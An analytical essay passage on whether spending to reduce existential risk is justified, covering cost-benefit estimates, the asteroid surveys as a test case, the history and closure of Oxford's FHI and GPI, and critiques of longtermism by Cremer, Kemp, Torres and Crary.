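Much smaller budgets might still be worthwhile, because Jones makes pessimistic assumptions about what low spending can achieve. In the main case, $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points, which is worth $4 billion to Americans. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion could lower the risk from AI by one in 100,000. If they are right and returns do not diminish, $10 billion would lower it by 0.01 percentage points, about 80 times as much, and be worth $330 billion. The case for spending more on AI safety depends on which guess is closer to the truth, and no experiment has measured how much spending lowers the risk.

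The minister and economist Andrew Leigh relied on Jones's work in the Australian Treasury lecture on extinction. He told economists that no "heroic ethical assumptions" were needed to take extinction seriously, because standard valuations of life already justify large sums. He gave Jones's main result as more than 8% of output, but that figure is the average of the simulations. He did not mention the problem with the model, so the lecture adds a prominent supporter to the argument but no new evidence about how much to spend.

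Leigh also argues that extinction differs in kind from wars and recessions because no economy recovers from it. This argument depends largely on counting people not yet born.

### What the asteroid surveys achieved

Asteroid detection is the best case for checking such calculations, because astronomers know roughly what they spent and how many objects they found. In 1998, NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. An impact by one could darken the sky and kill billions of people.

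Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids remain undiscovered from how often they detect ones they already know. If 79 of every 100 that a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue, the search is roughly 79% complete, although some are harder to see than others. Morrison (2008), in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, reprinted an assessment by the astronomer Alan Harris, who put the figure at 79% in June 2008, with 742 found out of about 940. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), 874 had been found by August 2025 and about 50 remained, so the search was about 95% complete.

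Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimates that the search had cost about $600 million in total. Over the same period, the estimated chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century fell from one in 5,000 to about one in 120,000. The estimate fell because the search showed that the asteroids it found will miss.

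To value the search, Newberry considers what it was worth before anyone knew the results. There was a one in 5,000 chance of finding an asteroid on course to hit within a century and kill about 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumes that advance warning would give a one in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. The expected benefit is

1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20 = 19,000 lives

at about $31,600 each. The one in 20 is a placeholder, since nobody has ever prevented an impact. If the true chance were one in two, the cost would be about $3,200 per life. NASA has changed the orbit of a small asteroid in a test, but The Washington Times (2026) reports officials saying that humanity has no way at present to deflect a dangerous one.

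Further searching would save fewer lives per dollar. Newberry estimates that another $1.2 billion could remove nearly all the remaining risk from asteroids of this size, at $75,000 per life. Accounting for the one in 20 chance that warning would help raises the cost to $1.5 million per life, almost 50 times that of the original search, though still well below what American agencies are willing to pay. The success of the surveys has also made Posner's $12 billion figure out of date. With the same death toll and value of life, a risk of one in 120,000 per century gives an expected loss of only $250 million a year.

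Smaller asteroids now make up more of the danger. A study by Asa Palley and colleagues, described by the Darden School of Business, used a decision tree with more than 200 branches to assess two new telescopes. It found that the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile was worth its $700 million cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, was worthwhile if a life is worth more than $3 million. The study put the cost of NEO Surveyor at $800 million, but the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives $1.6 billion. Doubling the cost would raise the threshold to about $6 million if the benefits stayed the same, so the telescope would still be worthwhile at the values of life used in the United States.

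Hardly any of this benefit comes from preventing extinction. According to *How much funding would it take to fully fund all extinction risk projects?*, Newberry's figures imply that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than ten kilometres across would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in 300 billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save about 0.03 lives on average.

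### Hazards that nobody can count

An asteroid follows a predictable path that does not change when people observe it. Open Philanthropy (2013), now Coefficient Giving, therefore described the risk from asteroids as "extremely quantifiable" in contrast to nuclear war. Analysts can count warheads, but not the crises that might lead to their use. Nobody can list all the people who might engineer a pathogen, and attackers may change their plans to get around a new defence. AI systems change so fast that a safety method that works on one may fail on its successor.

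Researchers can measure some of the steps towards safety, such as how many days earlier wastewater monitoring detects a virus, or how often a safety method stops an AI system from misbehaving in tests. But converting such results into percentage points of extinction risk still takes a guess. The asteroid surveys are good evidence that research can cheaply reduce uncertainty about an existential risk, but weak evidence that the same money would work as well against AI or engineered pathogens.

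Uncertainty about what works can justify research. Suppose that Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.1 or 0.01 percentage points. It would be worth either $517 billion or $52 billion to living Americans, so funding it would bring either a gain of $117 billion or a loss of $348 billion. The government would lose about $116 billion on average, so it should not fund the package. If a study could first show which figure was right, the government would fund the package only if the risk reduction was the larger one, for an average gain of about $58 billion. The study would be worth almost that much. No real study could remove all the uncertainty, but even one that only narrowed the range might be worth far more than it cost.

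### Permanent and recoverable losses

Because these studies count only deaths among people alive today, they treat extinction as only slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Parfit compares a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and by this count the two differ by 1% of the world's population. Suppose one policy lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, saving 330,000 Americans in expectation, and another lowers the chance of a war that would kill 95% of people by 0.11 percentage points, saving about 345,000. If the two cost the same, then by this method the second is better, even if the survivors of the war would certainly rebuild.

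Counting only people alive today changes priorities. Shulman and Thornley note that preventing nuclear war ranks higher, because Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe. Refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild rank lower. If a catastrophe has a 1.85% chance of happening in the next decade, a refuge that would save 1,000 people saves 18.5 in expectation. At $10 million per life, the refuge is worth at most $185 million, even though those 1,000 people might prevent extinction.

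Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on refuges by also counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. American regulators have done something similar for wheelchair access by counting what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to provide it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This approach respects the wishes of living people but justifies refuges only if enough of them care about future generations.

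For most other measures, Shulman and Thornley think that this approach would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight. They expect the best measures to pass either test, and each further measure to reduce risk by less. For example, if safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, either measure alone removes half the risk, but adding the other removes a further quarter of the original risk. Their argument is plausible, but they do not estimate how much risk would remain. Like the Lancet Commission's measure, their method could miss most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship.

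Counting only living people can even favour taking a risk of extinction. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considered an AI that might kill everyone but would otherwise bring rapid growth and cures for cancer and heart disease. If the AI halved death rates, even a fairly cautious person would accept about a 25% chance of extinction, because that person cares only about the total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

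## How research institutes have justified the focus, and their critics

The interests of people alive today can alone justify a good deal of work on existential risk, but most of the institutes that built the field first gave other reasons for it. The table compares six of these institutes.

| Institute | Reason that carries most weight | Does it treat permanent losses separately? | Main subjects |
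|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), 2005–2024 | Size of the future | Yes | AI, engineered pathogens, ways of judging unlikely risks |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, since 2011 | Harm to present and future people | Sometimes | Nuclear war, asteroids, AI |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), since 2012 | Harm on the scale of extinction or collapse | Not for collapse | AI, biology, the environment |
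| Global Challenges Foundation, since 2012 | Harm to large numbers of people | No | Climate, ecosystems, weapons, military AI, asteroids |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI), 2018–2025 | Neglect by universities | Yes, as a question to study | Whether existential risk deserves priority at all |
| Forethought, since 2018 | Size and quality of the future | Yes, including lock-in | Advanced AI, concentration of power, space |

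### How the reasons shaped the choice of hazards

Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford with money from the technology author James Martin, at first for only three years. Sandberg (2024) collects the institute's changing statements of purpose in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The first stated aim was to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2016 the institute required a research question to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and the staff needed some idea of how to make progress on it. These three tests are close to those of scale, neglectedness and tractability.

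Money also influenced what FHI studied. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg admits that staff sometimes did less relevant research to bring in money. AI became central partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, relied more on the argument from neglect, giving preference to projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. Its philosophers and economists asked what people should do if they want to do the most good, rather than working through a list of hazards, and their answers did not all favour existential risk. The publications listed in GPI's history of itself include Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, but also Thorstad's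 papers arguing that preventing catastrophe is much less valuable than advocates think.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Baum argued in 2015 that people can justify most precautions against catastrophe without appealing to the far future, because the disasters could happen soon and many precautions have other benefits. He thought a few measures did require that appeal. He later wrote a paper with Sandberg and others that sorted humanity's possible futures by their long-term path, so the distinction between permanent and recoverable losses matters in only some of his work.

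CSER, at Cambridge, studies risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including collapses that might not be permanent. Some of its researchers classify threats by which critical system they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why prevention might fail. This method draws attention to hazards that would be missing from a list of likely causes of extinction. For example, CSER researchers have studied moderate volcanic eruptions near busy shipping routes and undersea cables, because damage there could disrupt trade and communications worldwide.

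The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, uses a lower threshold for the risks it studies. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) defines these as events or processes that could threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. It covers five risks: climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It does not list loss of control over AI separately, although that risk gets most of the private money in this field. The report quotes Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, who describe justice and governance as levers that can stabilise or destabilise the world. They present justice as a means of preventing disaster, which is a weaker claim than that disaster matters because it would be unjust.

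MacAskill helped found two organisations called Forethought. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, the first worked on longtermism and global catastrophic risk from 2018 until it closed in 2024. The second, Forethought Research, published *Better Futures*. Forethought Research focuses more on permanence than any of the other institutes but less on extinction, because it looks for any change that could become locked in.

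Two institutes can agree on every fact about climate change and still give it different priority. An institute looking for neglected questions about permanent losses will tend to pass over climate change, because thousands of scientists already study it and some people would probably survive it. An institute concerned with harm to large numbers of people would not exclude it for either reason.

### Whether the research has reduced any risk

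Advocates often argue that research is a cheap way to reduce existential risk, since paying a few researchers might redirect much larger sums. But research only reduces risk if somebody uses it, the use changes a decision, and that decision lowers the risk more than it would have fallen anyway. There is good evidence that the research gets used, but much weaker evidence that it changes decisions or lowers risk.

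FHI had only about 40 staff at its largest, but governments listened to it. At least eight of its researchers spoke to the British parliament. Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General, and the British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* at the General Assembly. In 2021 FHI staff helped write a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister praised in a speech. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his account is not unbiased, lists many such contacts but does not identify a law or a budget that would have been different without them.

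The clearest practical use of existential risk research came during COVID-19. Early in 2020, the biosafety team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Others helped estimate how much measures such as closing schools had slowed the virus, in a paper that Sandberg says became one of the ten most cited in *Science*'s history. This work suggests that people who had thought about worse pandemics were useful in a real one, though COVID-19 was a recoverable disaster and nobody seems to have estimated how many lives the work saved.

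Some of the research changed what the field itself worked on. FHI staff calculated an upper limit on natural extinction risk from the survival of the species, and that limit is a good reason to spend less on supervolcanoes and more on new technology. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand found flaws in the arguments that particle accelerators could not destroy the planet. The accelerators were almost certainly safe, so their paper probably improved later safety analysis without preventing any disaster.

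The Future of Humanity Institute's largest effect may have been on people and organisations. One of its administrators, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its AI governance team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In its closing statement, the institute observed that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now pursue topics that once had only a marginal place in one philosophy department. Some of this would have happened anyway, as AI became more powerful.

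It is also unclear whether this influence made the world safer. *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Elon Musk recommended the book in 2014, and the next year he helped to found OpenAI, partly out of concern about safety. OpenAI then became one of the companies competing hardest to build the technology. The book may have raised the risk it described by bringing that competition forward, but it may also have lowered the risk by leading companies to hire safety researchers they would otherwise have done without. There is no way to test which effect was larger.

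The standard for success is nevertheless very low. The grants that Sandberg lists come to about £22 million, or roughly $30 million, and the institute never spent some of that. At $10 million per statistical life, preventing the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be worth $3.3 quadrillion. FHI would therefore have been worth its cost to Americans alone if it lowered the chance of human extinction by

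$30 million ÷ $3.3 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 110 million

This calculation is the best argument that research on existential risk is cheap, and it does not count future people. But no one could detect a change in risk of one in 110 million from the historical record, and if the institute had raised the risk by that much, the harm would have equaled its cost. So although a funder could reasonably take the gamble, the calculation cannot show that the research lowered the risk enough to justify its cost.

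GPI's effects are even harder to trace, because its main audience was other academics and donors. It held 20 workshops, and its pre-doctoral programme in economics sent students to universities such as Chicago, MIT and Oxford. Its publications include a submission to a UN body on governing AI. Perhaps its most useful work was criticism. For example, a donor who reads Thorstad's models has to consider whether later centuries will be safer.

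### The two Oxford closures

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Sandberg more bluntly calls it suffocation by bureaucracy, and reports that an administrator once counted the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

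The university has said much less. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". The spokesperson also recognised FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. According to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a post written that week, the closure appeared to result from decisions by the Faculty of Philosophy.

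The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not close for lack of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history, and much of it went unspent because of the hiring freeze. Scandal, a more common guess, cannot explain the freeze, which began more than a year before the two controversies that Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported alongside the closure: the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to related causes, and a racist email from the 1990s for which FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, apologised in January 2023. The controversies might have influenced the final decision to close, but the statements from the institute and the university don't indicate whether they did.

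Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. The institute also valued people who ignored "the normal academic game", which probably helped its research and hurt its relations with the faculty.

Even less is known about why GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its own history gives the date but no reason. It had received substantial grants not long before, including £2.4 million from Open Philanthropy for its running costs, so a sudden loss of its main funder is not an obvious explanation. This was the second closure at the university in 16 months, but without a stated reason, nobody outside can tell whether the two had a common cause.

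The closures weaken any plan that depends on one university protecting unusual research for decades, though they are not evidence about whether existential risk matters. They also complicate the argument that the field deserves priority because it is neglected, since much of the work has moved to companies and charities, where AI researchers can find jobs more easily than philosophers who want to question the whole field.

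### Cremer and Kemp on values and methods

The most detailed criticism came from within the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI researcher, and Kemp, who worked at CSER, agree that human extinction deserves study. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they argue has dominated the field. It combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond present human biology). By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while the paper in which Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed studying vulnerability and exposure had 24. The comparison exaggerates the gap because that paper was much newer.

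Cremer and Kemp first argue that the field's definitions rest on unstated moral choices. Ord proposes that humanity should reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then begin a "long reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They find Bostrom's early definition easier to argue with than the later, more neutral ones, because he openly said he valued technological maturity.

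Ord's defenders can answer that some outcomes, such as extinction, would be bad on almost any view, so people can prevent those while they debate the rest. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this. They want researchers to study the risk of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and which societies are good. Their objection is therefore strongest against claims about stagnation and dystopia, and weak against research on whether a pandemic could kill everyone.

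Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's methods is stronger. Many studies assess whether a single hazard could kill everyone. They think researchers should ask how much a hazard would add to the total risk in a world with particular weaknesses. Assessing hazards separately can miss dangers that arise when they combine. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth would probably not cause a global catastrophe directly. But if the spraying were offsetting a lot of warming and a nuclear war stopped it, temperatures would rise very fast, just when the survivors were least able to cope.

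Some critics argue that asking only about direct causes of extinction favours speculative dangers. Scientists know enough about climate change to rule out some scenarios, but they have less evidence for ruling out claims about an AI system that nobody has built. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing risks based on imagined scenarios. It does not show that the speculative dangers are small, since without data people could also underestimate them.

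Others in the field had similar worries about its risk estimates. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, reviewed the methods for estimating existential risks and made four suggestions for better practice. A later study, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that researchers often repeated claims based on poor uses of a method when better ones were available.

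Cremer and Kemp suspect that the field also takes technological progress for granted. They ask why researchers who fear new technology so rarely propose to stop it, and point out that countries have given up technologies before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty banned such tactics. But changing the weather was never a very effective weapon, so it was much easier to give up than AI would be. The criticism is also less true of the field than it was. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which funds and campaigns for work on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

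### Who decides, and what a remedy might do

Cremer and Kemp also object that the researchers are unlike the people whose future they discuss. Most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area. In one survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The association's members are a poor proxy for existential risk researchers, though most authors in the field are also men.

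Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can be true, but argue that a varied group is more likely to find the truth. They cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse problem-solvers outperform a group of the best individuals. In that model, everyone can recognise a better answer once someone finds it. Researchers on existential risk usually cannot, because no experiment reveals whose estimate was right. The theorem therefore supports Cremer and Kemp's argument less than it appears to, though diversity may still help by exposing assumptions that similar people share.

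The critics' most serious charge is that the research could cause a disaster. Governments have often used emergencies to gain powers and then kept them, and extinction sounds like the largest emergency of all. The danger of nuclear war led the United States to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would be necessary if a future invention made mass destruction easy. One possibility is that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which officials monitor so that they can intervene. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator could use such a paper as a justification.

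Bostrom's argument was conditional. He asked what could stabilise a world with that kind of technology, and had warned since 2002 that governments might exploit fear of existential risk. But politicians may ignore the condition, and the paper included a box of policy implications. The evidence for this harm is about as indirect as the evidence for the field's benefits. Cremer and Kemp offer historical analogies and a plausible mechanism, but no case in which a government took emergency powers because of research on existential risk.

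As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp would put proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would hear evidence and deliberate before deciding. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended demanding measures, which is some reason to think the public would take a distant danger seriously. Deliberation also seems better than polling on a subject where people's answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the future. An assembly would not represent future generations, though Cremer and Kemp could reply that a small group of philosophers doesn't either. Assembly members might also prefer to spend the money on health care.

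### The charge of neglecting present injustice

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once contributed to the field, attacked longtermism in a widely read 2021 essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Torres argued that if trillions of future lives are at stake, the suffering or death of millions of people now can seem acceptable if it slightly improves humanity's chance of survival. Most longtermists reject such trade-offs, and many accept moral rules against harming people for a greater good. But those rules don't follow from counting the lives at stake, so they need a separate ethical basis.

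In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that the field is wrong to judge the world from an abstract viewpoint that treats wellbeing as a quantity to add up. She thinks that understanding what is wrong with racism or colonialism requires knowing the history of particular groups and institutions, which the abstract method leaves out. She therefore also rejects a compromise suggested by Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer proposed concentrating on poverty and education, which would do good even if this century turns out not to be decisive.

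Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill guessed that some people would survive even 15°C of warming, and Ord thought 13°C would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Crary considers it callous to dwell on such questions when warming is already killing people, many of them in poor and Indigenous communities that did little to cause it. Ord did call 13°C of warming a calamity of unprecedented scale. Whether anyone would survive is also a factual question, and answering it does not make the deaths acceptable.

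Yet Crary has identified a kind of loss that the distinction between permanent and recoverable losses can hide. If a rising sea destroys an island nation, the survivors' culture may be gone forever, as the Aztec state is, even though humanity can recover. A ranking based only on humanity's total prospects gives such a loss almost no weight, and people who care about justice have good reason to want a second ranking as well.

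Some defenders reply that effective altruists could also assess movements for social change, even if they have usually preferred simpler projects such as bednets. Crary answers that their method would make them misjudge those movements. That seems too strong as a general claim, since historians and economists estimate what gaining the vote or civil rights achieved, but it is more convincing as a description of what the field has funded.

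Crary also suggests that longtermism has succeeded because it suits rich donors, who can see themselves as saviours without having to question how they made their money. This may help explain why the view spread, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. The objection also doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's argument, which uses ordinary valuations of living people's safety and doesn't depend on longtermism.

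### Dependence on a few donors

A handful of people have paid for much of the field. Cremer and Kemp report that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million and that the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin supported a later programme there. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helped start CSER. GPI began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy's two main grants to FHI totalled more than three times what the Martin School, an insurance company and private donors had together given it up to 2016.

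One danger is that institutes can lose this funding. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, after its charitable fund had committed about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to another related organisation. Creditors could then try to recover the money the fund had already paid.

It is harder to tell whether donors influence conclusions. When an earlier version of their paper appeared in 2021, Cremer and Kemp wrote online that senior scholars had told them privately that criticism might cost them funding. They did not name the scholars, so others cannot check how common the fear was or whether any funder would have withheld money over criticism. GPI is evidence against such influence, since it took Open Philanthropy's money and published some of the most damaging criticism of the case for prioritizing existential risk. Donors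 may have more effect on which questions researchers ask than on the answers. The managers of the Long Term Future Fund, which supported many kinds of work on the long-run future, announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were closing it, while the fund's parent charity opened a new fund for risks from AI alone.

Public money distorts research as well. FHI studied human enhancement in its early years because a European grant paid for it, and could follow its own priorities only after a private foundation supported it. A mix of public and private funders with different aims would probably protect an institute better than either kind alone.

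### Reforms

Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and natural disaster research, and bring in people with different values. The field has adopted some of these proposals. CSER researchers included their chapter in an anthology of the field's work, alongside other chapters on democracy and risk. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) examined how the field might develop, with contributors from universities and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

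Hiring has been harder to change. Sandberg agrees that FHI benefited from variety, but says Oxford made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy or anyone without a conventional academic career. He says this sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to avoid such rules, find friendly people who can explain the institute to its host, and value long-term funding above large grants.

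The proposal for citizens' assemblies has made the least progress. Neither FHI's history of itself nor GPI's mentions submitting a recommendation to an assembly. A trial would not be expensive. An institute could give a randomly chosen group several weekends of evidence on, say, whether to restrict research on dangerous viruses, and compare the group's decision with the experts' advice. If the two differed, a second group could hear the experts' reasons before deciding, which would help show whether the disagreement was about facts or values.
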